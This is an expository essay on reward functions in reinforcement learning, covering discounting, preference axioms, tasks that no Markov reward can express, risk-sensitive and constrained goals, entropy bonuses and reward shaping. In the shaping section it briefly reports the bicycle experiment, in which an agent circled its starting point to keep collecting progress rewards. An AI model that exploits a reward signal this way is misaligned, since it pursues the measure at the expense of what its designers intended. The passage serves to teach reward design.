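Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that may use a different list of weights each day. They prove that it keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each day's weights for the remaining dates are proportional to the weights it gave those dates on the first day. Ana satisfies this condition if she sets her hyperbolic weights for all dates on the first day and keeps them.

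If the weights depend only on the delay, the condition is much stricter. On day 1, the weights for days 1, 2 and 3 are D(0), D(1) and D(2), while on day 0 they were D(1), D(2) and D(3). The two lists are proportional only if

D(1)/D(0) = D(2)/D(1) = D(3)/D(2),

and the same holds for all later days. The weights must therefore be 1, γ, γ² and so on. Lattimore and Hutter trace this result to Robert Strotz, who published a version of it in 1955.

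Changing plans can leave an agent much worse off. Suppose an agent can cash in a prize once, and the prize is ½ on the first day, ⅔ on the second, ¾ on the third and so on. An agent that gives today and tomorrow equal weight and ignores everything later plans each day to cash in the next day, so it waits forever and gets nothing. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the prizes on the first four days are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 when viewed from the first day, and the agent cashes in on the third.

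An agent that knows its weights will change can do better by treating its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single day's self would gain by deviating. There may be several equilibria. In the prize example, one is to cash in on any odd day, which gives the agent ½, and another is to cash in on any even day, which gives it ⅔. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a constant discount, do little harm.

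#### Changing the rewards instead

Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, imitate hyperbolic discounting with a constant discount by transforming the rewards. They consider episodes with a single reward at the end and compare that reward with a fixed immediate reward r. Their transformation is

g(R) = r · exp(η(R/r − 1)), with η = −ln γ / κ.

Let r be $100, κ = 0.2 and γ = ½. Under hyperbolic discounting, $100 now is as good as $120 tomorrow or $140 the day after. The transformed reward is g(100) = 100 and doubles with every extra $20, so g(120) = 200 and g(140) = 400. Multiplying by ½ for each day of delay reduces both to 100.

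However, the transformation matches hyperbolic discounting only in comparisons with the immediate $100. The transformed value of $110 is about 141, or 71 if it comes a day later, so Ana takes $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further away, both values shrink by the same factor, so she still prefers the $100 and doesn't show the change of mind that motivated hyperbolic discounting. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the two methods also make different predictions when there are several rewards or the rewards are uncertain. A mixture of several constant discounts can approximate hyperbolic weights too, but it creates the same conflict between plans if the agent recalculates every day.

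### Comparing policies that never end

Bowling and colleagues compare policies without assigning utilities to endless histories. Under their rule, Ana considers one policy at least as good as another if there is some number N such that, for every n ≥ N, she considers its lottery over histories of length n at least as good as the other's. The first policy can be worse at lengths below N, however large N is.

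When the five axioms hold, the rule compares policies by their running totals. A policy's running total after n steps is the expected discounted sum of its first n rewards. For each n, the policy with the larger running total has the better lottery, so the rule compares these totals for all sufficiently large n. The rule covers three standard objectives.

With a constant discount below 1 and bounded rewards, each policy's running total of expected discounted reward approaches a limit, which is its expected return. If one policy has a higher limit than another, its running total eventually exceeds the other's and stays above it.

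In an episodic task, such as a series of games, the last move of each game has a discount of 0. That 0 multiplies every later reward, so the running total stops changing once the first game ends. The rule then ranks policies by their expected total for that game.

With a discount of 1, the totals may grow forever, and researchers often compare the average reward per step instead. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher running total. The total after n steps is roughly n times the average, so even a small difference in the averages eventually outweighs any early lead. Suppose one plan for Ana's stall earns 1 every day, while another earns 100 on the first day and 0.9 on each day after that. Both totals reach 991 on day 991, and after that the first plan is ahead.

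The rule can also distinguish between plans with the same average. A plan that earns 100 on the first day and 1 on every later day has the same average as one that earns 1 every day, but its running total is always 99 higher. Bowling and colleagues prove that when the averages are equal, such a lasting difference, which they call a difference in bias, decides the comparison.

#### Plans the rule can't rank

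Suppose Ana's stall can open only every second day. If it opens on odd days, it earns 1 on the first day, because few people know about it yet, and 2 each time after that. If it opens on even days, it earns 2 each time. With no discounting, the running totals are:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open on odd days | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Open on even days | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
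| Difference | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Neither plan ever stays ahead, so neither is at least as good as the other. Ana isn't indifferent between them, because indifference would require each to be at least as good as the other. Both plans earn an average of 1 per day, so comparing their averages doesn't show which is better. We could call the plans equally good because the differences between them average 0 over time, but that would be an additional assumption. Ana's complete ranking of lotteries over finite histories therefore doesn't give her a complete ranking of endless policies.

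Discounting doesn't remove the problem entirely. With a discount of ½, suppose one plan earns 1 on the first day and nothing afterwards, while another earns ⅔ on the first day, then +1 and −1 on alternate days. Both returns are 1, but the second plan's discounted running totals are ⅔, 7/6, 11/12, 25/24 and so on, alternately below and above 1. The rule can't rank these two plans either, although they are equally good when compared by return.

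Without discounting, the ranking of policies can also violate continuity. Consider three plans:

- Double: 2 every day.
- Windfall: 100 on the first day and 1 on every later day.
- Steady: 1 every day.

Double is better than Windfall, which is better than Steady. Continuity would require a gamble between Double and Steady that is exactly as good as Windfall. If the chance of Double is p, the gamble's expected total after n days is (1 + p)n, compared with n + 99 for Windfall. For any p above 0, the gamble is ahead once n exceeds 99/p. For p = 0, the gamble is just Steady and stays behind. No value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as Windfall, so no utility function for endless policies can have expected values that match the ranking.

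Pitis rules out such goals. Following Steady for n days and then earning nothing would have a utility of n, which has no limit as n grows, so horizon continuity fails. His axioms therefore exclude the undiscounted stall and average reward in general, but they also ensure that every prospect has a utility and that any two can be compared.

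## Goals that break one of the axioms

By the Markov Reward Theorem, a preference relation without a Markov reward must violate at least one of the five axioms. A goal can also fail because it isn't a preference relation on lotteries over histories. Researchers have proposed goals that fail in each of these ways. Knowing which axiom a goal breaks helps us decide whether to give up the goal or the axiom.

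### Acceptable policies in a fixed environment

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent only through rewards. The environment has finitely many states and actions, a constant discount and known transition probabilities. A policy assigns one action to each state. The designer can state the task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same expected return from the start state, while every other policy has a lower one
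- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length

For each kind, some tasks have no Markov reward, and one example covers all three. Suppose Ana's robot can water the fern (w) or leave it (l), once in the morning and once in the evening, and the state shows only the time of day. Ana wants exactly one watering, so wl and lw are acceptable, and ww and ll are not. The returns are

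- wl: r(morning, w) + γ · r(evening, l)
- lw: r(morning, l) + γ · r(evening, w)
- ww: r(morning, w) + γ · r(evening, w)
- ll: r(morning, l) + γ · r(evening, l)

The first two returns have the same sum as the last two, so the two acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the other two.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A reward can meet this requirement if Ana wants at least one watering, but not if she wants exactly one. In the first case, equal returns for ww, wl and lw would force ll to have the same return, but a reward of 1 per watering puts all three above ll.

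This failure has a more general cause. If a policy isn't optimal, we can improve it by changing its action in a single state. We can therefore turn any acceptable policy into the best one by changing one state at a time, without ever lowering the return, and every policy along the way must be acceptable too. The policies wl and lw differ in two states, and neither policy in between is acceptable. The same problem arises if a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but any two differ in every cell. Adding the direction of the first move to the state would solve the problem.

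A second kind of counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. Suppose the only acceptable policy keeps the robot in the kitchen forever and would make it sweep if it were in the garden. Another policy also keeps it in the kitchen but would make it rest in the garden. The two policies have the same return under any reward function, so no reward can make the first policy better.

The original theorem is that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In their later summary, Abel and Ho state that every finite environment has such a set, which is false. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for all others expresses any set.

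### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For each policy, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps less because of the discount. Multiplying each frequency by the matching reward and adding the products gives the expected return. The expected return is therefore linear in the rewards, so the designer's requirements become linear equations and inequalities that a standard solver can handle.

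Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires that they all have equal returns and that their neighbours have lower returns. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The algorithm doesn't need to check more distant policies, because if one had a return as high as the acceptable policies, we could improve it one state at a time until it became acceptable. The last unacceptable policy along the way would be a neighbour whose return was too high. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but only eight differ from any given policy in exactly one state.

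The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if the rewards can be any numbers. If the designer can use only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each variant of a small environment. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. The researchers varied these four numbers, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every variant, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew and as their policies became more different. But random sets of policies are a poor sample of the tasks people want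 done, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

In another experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire aimed in a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is. With the rewards that the designers' algorithm had computed, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual +1 and −1, its final policy differed slightly from the acceptable ones, because those rewards make different behaviour optimal.

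#### More than one environment

A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In an example from Abel and colleagues, there are two rooms, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. It should choose the first action in room 1 and the second action in room 2. In one environment, the first action means "stay" and the second means "switch rooms", so an agent that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there. In the other environment, the meanings are reversed, and it ends up in room 2. If rewards depend only on the room, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and room 2 in the second.

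The conflict disappears if rewards may depend on the action too, because a reward of 1 for the right action in each room and 0 otherwise works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that other examples produce similar conflicts even when rewards depend on the action.

#### Where the two counterexamples go wrong

Bowling and colleagues explain the two counterexamples differently. The example of the robot that never enters the garden satisfies the axioms but violates the assumption that Ana compares policies only by the lotteries they produce, because both policies produce the same history with certainty. If Ana cares what her robot would do in a fire, it is probably because a fire could happen. Once the environment gives a fire even a tiny probability, the two policies produce different lotteries, and she can prefer one of them without violating the assumption.

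The goal of exactly one watering violates the fifth axiom, for the same reason as the goal of exactly one coffee. Ana prefers to water in the evening if she didn't water in the morning, and prefers not to if she did. A discount factor can shrink a preference or remove it, but can't reverse it, so whichever evening she prefers by itself, one of the two mornings breaks the axiom. If she is indifferent between the evenings, both mornings do. Bowling and colleagues consider only the morning with watering and conclude that no discount factor fits, but that doesn't follow, because she might prefer an evening without watering anyway.

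### Limits on an average

Many practical tasks involve maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward, r₁, while keeping the expected total of another, r₂, at or above a bound. Suppose Ana wants her market stall to earn as much as possible without using more water, on average, than its allowance. Let r₁ be the profit and r₂ the unused part of the allowance, which is negative if she exceeds it. She prefers any plan within the limit to any plan that breaks it, and between two plans within the limit, she prefers the one with the higher expected profit.

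This goal violates independence. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Expected profit | Expected water left over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Ana prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. A coin toss can mix each of them with C. On average, the mixture of A and C makes a profit of 0 and leaves ½ unit of water, while the mixture of B and C makes a profit of 5 and leaves 0 units. Both mixtures are within the limit, so she prefers the one that contains B.

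The goal also violates continuity. Suppose plans A and B both use exactly the water allowance, with profits of 10 and 5, while plan C exceeds it by 1 and makes no profit. She prefers A to B and B to C. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise exceeds the allowance by 1 − p on average. For every p below 1, the gamble breaks the limit and is worse than B. At p = 1 it is A, which is better than B. No value of p makes her indifferent between the gamble and B, as continuity requires. Bowling and colleagues make both points with a small environment of their own, although their continuity example mixes B with C, whereas the axiom mixes A with C.

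A price for water cannot always replace the limit. With a price of λ > 0, the agent maximises r₁ + λ · r₂. Suppose Ana can have only a busy day, with profit 10 and water use one unit over the limit, or a quiet day, with profit 0 and water use one unit under it. The best plan within the limit is to toss a fair coin, for an expected profit of 5. Under the price, a busy day is worth 10 − λ and a quiet day is worth λ, so the agent always chooses a busy day if λ is below 5 and a quiet day if λ is above 5. At λ = 5, it is indifferent between all plans, including the busy day that breaks the limit, so no price makes the coin toss the only best plan.

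Whether this is a problem for the axioms depends on why Ana's limit applies to an average. If she opens the stall on many days, busy and quiet days offset each other within a single history. She can then limit the total water used in a history and give a much lower utility to histories that exceed the limit. This goal satisfies the first four axioms, and it has a Markov reward if the state includes the water used so far. If she opens the stall only once and the coin has already landed on a busy day, the quiet day that didn't happen saves no water. Independence requires her to ignore that quiet day, and I think that is right.

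Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have goals with limits of this kind. They accept that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis, since one function can combine hunger, temperature and other drives into a single number. But body temperature has lethal limits, so they regard a drive as a minimum requirement instead of a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Its best policy may be random, such as foraging with probability one half.

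The lethal limits themselves don't support this argument. An animal that overheats in one history isn't saved by staying cool in another, so the limit applies to each history separately and can be expressed by giving death a low utility. The survival budget does violate independence, because it limits a probability. But Hamidi and Deacon would have to show that animals follow such a budget, rather than accepting more risk when they could gain more food.

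### Penalties for risk

Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk-sensitive goals with a task of two steps. Chance first gives a reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then the agent chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose we score a policy by the mean of the total minus four times its variance:

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
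| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The best policy gives up a point after a lucky start to remove all the variance. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't do this, and choosing at random doesn't help, so its best score is 0.5. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state solves it. That is correct for the best policy. If the state includes the first reward, the designer can set the new reward to 1 when the final total is 1 and to 0 otherwise, and the agent will choose the opposite of the first reward.

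However, no amount of memory can reproduce the whole ranking, because the score also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, so Ana prefers the 2. But if each is mixed half-and-half with a guaranteed 1, the first mixture gives 1 or 2 and scores 0.5, while the second always gives 1 and scores 1. She now prefers the second, which means she would turn down a free chance of an extra point.

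She also changes her plan under this score. Before the first reward, she intends to choose its opposite. If she gets a 1 and then recalculates, either choice gives a certain total, so there is no variance left to avoid. A total of 2 now scores higher than a total of 1, so she takes the extra point.

#### The Allais paradox

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues say that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and they cite a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In terms of utilities, the first choice means that

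u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.89 · u(1) + 0.01 · u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 · u(1) from both sides and adding 0.89 · u(0) gives

0.11 · u(1) + 0.89 · u(0) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.90 · u(0),

which is the opposite of the second choice.

Their conclusion is too broad, because exponential utility makes Ana averse to risk and satisfies all four axioms. Independence excludes only attitudes to risk that no utility function can express, such as a penalty on variance. Bowling and colleagues also point out, about human irrationality in general, that people's behavior differs from the goals they would express. Someone who would bitterly regret turning down a certain million could make the two choices consistent by including that regret in the outcome, but someone who makes both choices without such regret has a preference that no reward can represent.

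#### Tracking the return so far

Another common measure is conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. It also violates independence. If Ana judges by the worst half, she prefers a certain return of 1 to a certain return of 0. But if we mix each half-and-half with a return of −10, the worst half is −10 both times and she is indifferent.

Even so, a reward can lead to the best policy. For any threshold b, we can define a utility that equals the return minus b if the return is below b, and 0 otherwise. For the right b, a policy that maximises the expected value of this utility also has the highest conditional value at risk. To maximise this expected utility, the agent has to know how close its return so far is to b.

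*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* provides this information by adding a number called the stock to the state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced it in 2011 for conditional value at risk. With a constant discount γ, the update after each reward is

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

Suppose γ = ½, the initial stock is 0 and the first two rewards are 4 and 2. The stock is 8 after the first reward and (8 + 2)/½ = 20 after the second. The return so far is 4 + ½ · 2 = 5, which is ¼ of 20. The stock expresses the return so far on the same scale as the next reward. If that reward is 4, the final return is ¼ · (20 + 4) = 6. The agent can compare the stock with the rewards it might still receive without knowing how many steps have passed.

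The initial stock can also specify a target. If the stock starts at −5 and the agent prefers a final sum as close to 0 as possible, the agent will aim for a return of 5. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent reached different final scores when the experimenters changed its initial stock. The method also covers goals that involve keeping several quantities near their targets, such as an animal's temperature and water level.

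The method doesn't work for every measure of risk. It relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and keeps the best continuation for each state and stock. With the variance penalty, this gives the wrong policy. After a first reward of 1, a certain total of 2 beats a certain total of 1, and after a first reward of 0, a certain total of 1 beats a certain total of 0. The algorithm would therefore always choose a second reward of 1, which scores only 0.5. Working backwards requires that improving one part of a mixture improves the whole, and the variance penalty violates this.

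### Several objectives with different discounts

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a task from each of three classes: risk-sensitive, multi-objective and modal. Most tasks in each class can't be expressed this way. Modal tasks concern what is possible, for example that a robot should always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there. A history doesn't record what the robot could have done, so preferences over histories can't express this in general. In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow the robot to return and reward it for being in them.

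A goal can have several objectives without breaking an axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer can give each objective a fixed weight and all have the same discount, the weighted sum of their rewards is a Markov reward. The weights may be hard to choose, as in any difficult trade-off.

Combining objectives with different discounts causes a deeper problem, as the earlier example of work and play showed. Pitis (2023) proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency. He also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if two prospects are equally good under every objective, they are equally good under the combined preference. The combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, by a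 theorem of John Harsanyi.

Suppose a household robot serves two neighbours, Ana and Ben, and gives them equal weight. Ana discounts by 0.5 per day and Ben by 0.9.

1. Take two plans for tomorrow that differ only in whether the robot bakes a cake. Ana values the cake at 1 and Ben doesn't care. If the plans start a day later, the difference in combined utility shrinks from 1 to 0.5.
2. Take two other plans that differ only in whether the robot repairs a bicycle. Ben values the repair at 1 and Ana doesn't care. After a day's delay, this difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9.
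3. A Markov reward for the combined preference would need a single discount for that day, and it would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

This violates the fifth axiom. Requiring everyone to use the same discount would avoid the violation, but Ana and Ben might then not recognise the resulting preferences as their own.

If the weights change over time instead, as they did for work and play, the robot keeps to its plan, but Ana may come to dislike it. After ten days, her weight has fallen to 0.5¹⁰ and Ben's to 0.9¹⁰, so his wishes count about 357 times as much as hers. She accepted this on the first day because she cared little about the distant future, but by then she cares about the current day as much as she once cared about the first.

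Pitis therefore suggests a compromise in which the robot mixes the changing weights with the original ones every day. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts. He tests this on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent comes to value only occasional play over the first ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, the best plan is worth 3.2. With η = 0, the past does not count and the result is worth 2.635. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The agent departs from its first plan only after gaining most of that plan's value.

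### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to the completeness axiom because some things may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose Ana can become a musician or a lawyer and considers neither career better. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year as a musician would make her prefer music. If it doesn't, she can't compare the two careers. A reward function can't represent such preferences, because it gives every history a return, and any two returns can be compared.

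A designer like Ana, who cannot rank some pairs of options, can still use rewards. The reward only has to agree with the comparisons she does make, which is all Abel and colleagues required of a reward for a partial ordering in 2021. The agent must still choose between options she hasn't ranked, and she has no grounds to object to either choice. But the reward also fixes a rate at which the agent will trade one value for the other in every future choice, and she may never have accepted any such rate.

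Another possibility is to drop the axiom, as Robert Aumann did in 1962. Ana could use several utility functions and consider one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. But a series of permissible choices can then leave her with something worse than she had at the start. She might give up the musician's career with the extra €100 for the lawyer's career, since neither is better, and then exchange that for the musician's career without the €100. To prevent this, she has to remember what she gave up, so her choices depend on the past.

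Hamidi and Deacon apply the objection to evolution. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and neither is better. They argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and reproduce, which is a threshold to pass. They infer that this goal has no complete ordering and therefore no scalar reward.

I don't think a grasshopper's own preferences must have gaps just because nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. A threshold also gives a complete ordering, with utility 1 for every history that passes and 0 for every history that fails. The histories that pass are equally good, which is indifference rather than a gap in the ordering. The argument is stronger as a claim that evolution has no preferences at all, but then evolution isn't a counterexample to completeness, because the axioms apply only to things that have preferences.

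### Entropy bonuses

Many learning algorithms deliberately reward randomness. They add a bonus proportional to the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. If q(a) is the value of action a, the best policy under this bonus is the softmax policy, which chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(β · q(a)). A higher β makes the policy less random. The value of the situation is then

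V = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · q(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions.

The log-sum-exp formula for the value of a choice violates independence. If two actions are each worth 1, any lottery between them should also be worth 1, but with β = 1 the formula gives 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proposes to resolve the conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. It applies independence only to chance in the environment and to lotteries over deterministic policies. When the agent itself chooses, the situation may be worth more than a lottery with the same outcomes, because the agent could have chosen differently.

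He then adds two main conditions for the agent's choices:

- The ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.

The first condition is a version of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence despite the similar name. If there are at least three actions and better ones are always more likely, this condition leads to the softmax policy. The ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d₁ + d₂ must be the product of the ratios for differences of d₁ and d₂, and only exponential functions have this property. The second condition, together with the requirement that improving an action never lowers the value of the situation, gives the formula for V. Including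 an action with probability p must add −(1/β) · log(1 − p) to the value of the situation. In the example, each action has probability ½, and removing one reduces the value from 1 + log 2 to 1, which matches this amount.

Pitis acknowledges that the second condition is a strong assumption and that much of his result depends on it. The argument from being able to choose differently also has limited force in an ordinary MDP. Flexibility is useful when the agent may learn something before it acts, but expected utility already includes that benefit. If the agent knows that two actions are each worth 1, it gains no reward from being able to switch. The bonus then reflects a preference for having a choice, and Pitis calls giving an agent that preference a design decision.

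The proposal also does not bring these goals within the reward hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues formalise it. An agent could toss a coin to choose between two actions, or nature could toss the coin beforehand and assign the agent a deterministic policy. Both arrangements produce the same lottery over histories, but only the first earns the bonus. A reward that depends only on the history has the same expected value in both cases, so it cannot reproduce the bonus.

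The first condition fails when actions are near-duplicates. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Duplicates also inflate the value. With β = 1, ten copies of an action worth 1 have a value of 1 + log 10, or about 3.3, so the agent prefers them to a single action worth 3. Grouping similar actions and choosing a group first can correct the probabilities, but someone then has to decide which actions are similar.

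## Why many reward functions express the same preferences

Two theorems about rewards appear to contradict each other. According to the Markov Reward Theorem, Ana's preferences determine her reward function up to a positive scale factor. If rewards of 4 for a hike and 2 for a boat trip represent her preferences, then so do 40 and 20, but 5 and 2 do not. Yet in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that there are infinitely many ways to add a different number to the reward for each transition without changing which policies are optimal.

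Both theorems are correct, because they concern different preferences. To see how the theorems fit together, we need to know how each change to the rewards affects the return.

### Adding a constant to every utility

The Markov Reward Theorem sets the utility of the empty history to 0, so Ana can rescale her utilities but not shift them. Rescaling multiplies the rewards by the same factor and leaves the discount factors unchanged, because they are ratios of utility differences.

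Suppose we don't set the empty history to 0 and instead add a constant c to every utility, so that u′(h) = u(h) + c. Then

u′(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) + c = r(t) + γ(t) · (u′(h) − c) + c.

Collecting the terms with c gives

u′(t · h) = r′(t) + γ(t) · u′(h), with r′(t) = r(t) + c · (1 − γ(t)) and u′(ε) = c.

On Ana's holiday, a hike had a reward of 4 and a discount factor of ½, while a boat trip had a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 1. With c = 10, the reward for a hike rises to 9 and the reward for a boat trip stays at 2. A hike followed by a boat trip is now worth 9 + ½ · (2 + 10) = 15, which is 10 more than before.

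The 10 inside the brackets is the utility of the empty history, and we can't leave it out. With the new rewards alone, two hikes would be worth 9 + ½ · 9 = 13.5, and a boat trip followed by a hike would be worth 2 + 9 = 11. But Ana is indifferent between these holidays, which both had a utility of 6. The new rewards therefore represent her preferences only if every history ends with a reward of 10, discounted like any other.

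### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number b to every reward is a different operation. With a constant discount factor γ, it raises the return of a history with n transitions by

b · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

Adding a constant b to every reward raises the return of a history of length n by an amount that depends only on n, so histories of the same length keep their order. If histories are endless and the discount factor γ is below 1, every return rises by b/(1 − γ), and the order stays the same.

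Adding the same constant to every reward can change the order of preferences when histories have different lengths. Suppose Ana doesn't discount, and she can take either a job that lasts one day and earns 5 or a job that lasts three days and earns 1 per day. The short job is better because it earns 5 in total, while the long one earns 3. If we add 2 to every reward, the short job earns 7 and the long one earns 9, so the long job becomes better.

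*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes one of Ng and colleagues' test environments, in which adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. An agent crosses a grid to a goal in the opposite corner and earns −1 for each step, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 1 to every reward makes all policies equally good, and adding 2 makes it best never to reach the goal.

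When discount factors vary, adding a constant to every reward can change preferences even between histories of equal length. Adding 2 to both rewards on Ana's holiday gives 6 for a hike and 4 for a boat trip. Two hikes are then worth 6 + ½ · 6 = 9, and a boat trip followed by a hike is worth 4 + 6 = 10. Ana was indifferent between these plans before, but their values now differ because the extra 2 on the second day counts in full after a boat trip and only half after a hike.

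### Potential-based shaping

An agent may have to act for a long time before it earns any reward, so designers often add rewards for progress. This is called shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

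Klassen gives a smaller version, with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right. The agent now earns 2 − 1 = 1 by moving right and then back left, and it can repeat this forever. Subtracting 3 for each move to the left fixes this. Moving right and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

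Ng and colleagues' method generalises this remedy. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from s to s′. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

For a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

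γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ · (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁))
+ γ² · (γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))
= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, so the potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel. After n steps, shaping has changed the return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the states in between. If the original reward is 0 everywhere and γ = 1, the return is just this difference in potential, which is a path-oblivious utility.

The calculation also works when each transition has its own discount factor, provided that each shaping reward uses the factor of its own transition. Let γᵢ be the factor for the step from sᵢ₋₁ to sᵢ. The shaping reward for this step is γᵢΦ(sᵢ) − Φ(sᵢ₋₁), and the return multiplies it by γ₁γ₂…γᵢ₋₁. The potential Φ(sᵢ) therefore enters with the weight γ₁γ₂…γᵢ. The next step subtracts it with exactly this weight, so the total is

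γ₁γ₂…γₙ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If a designer used a single γ in the shaping rewards while the true discount factors varied, the potentials in between would not cancel.

#### When the potentials at the two ends matter

The potential of the initial state doesn't affect a choice between policies that start in the same state. If the initial state is random, its expected potential is still the same for every policy. The initial potential matters only when someone compares histories with different initial states, as Pitis's theory requires.

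The potential of the last state has no effect on the order in these cases:

- The history is endless, the discount factor is a constant below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The weight γⁿ then shrinks to 0.
- The last transition of an episode has a discount factor of 0, which makes the whole product 0.
- Every history ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0. Without discounting, any other potential would do too, as long as it is the same for every terminal state.

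With discounting, a nonzero potential at a terminal state would count for less the later the agent reached it, so it would change how short histories compare with long ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines potential functions to be 0 at terminal states.

This requirement explains when we can add a constant to every reward. For γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every state gives a shaping reward of 0.9 · (−20) + 20 = 2 per step, so adding 2 to every reward is a case of shaping. If a history ends, however, its last step leads to a state with a potential of 0, so that step must earn an extra 20 instead of 2. This 20 is the discounted value, at that step, of earning an extra 2 per step forever. Every return then rises by 20, regardless of the history's length. The final reward of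 10 on Ana's holiday has the same purpose, because adding c to every utility is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c.

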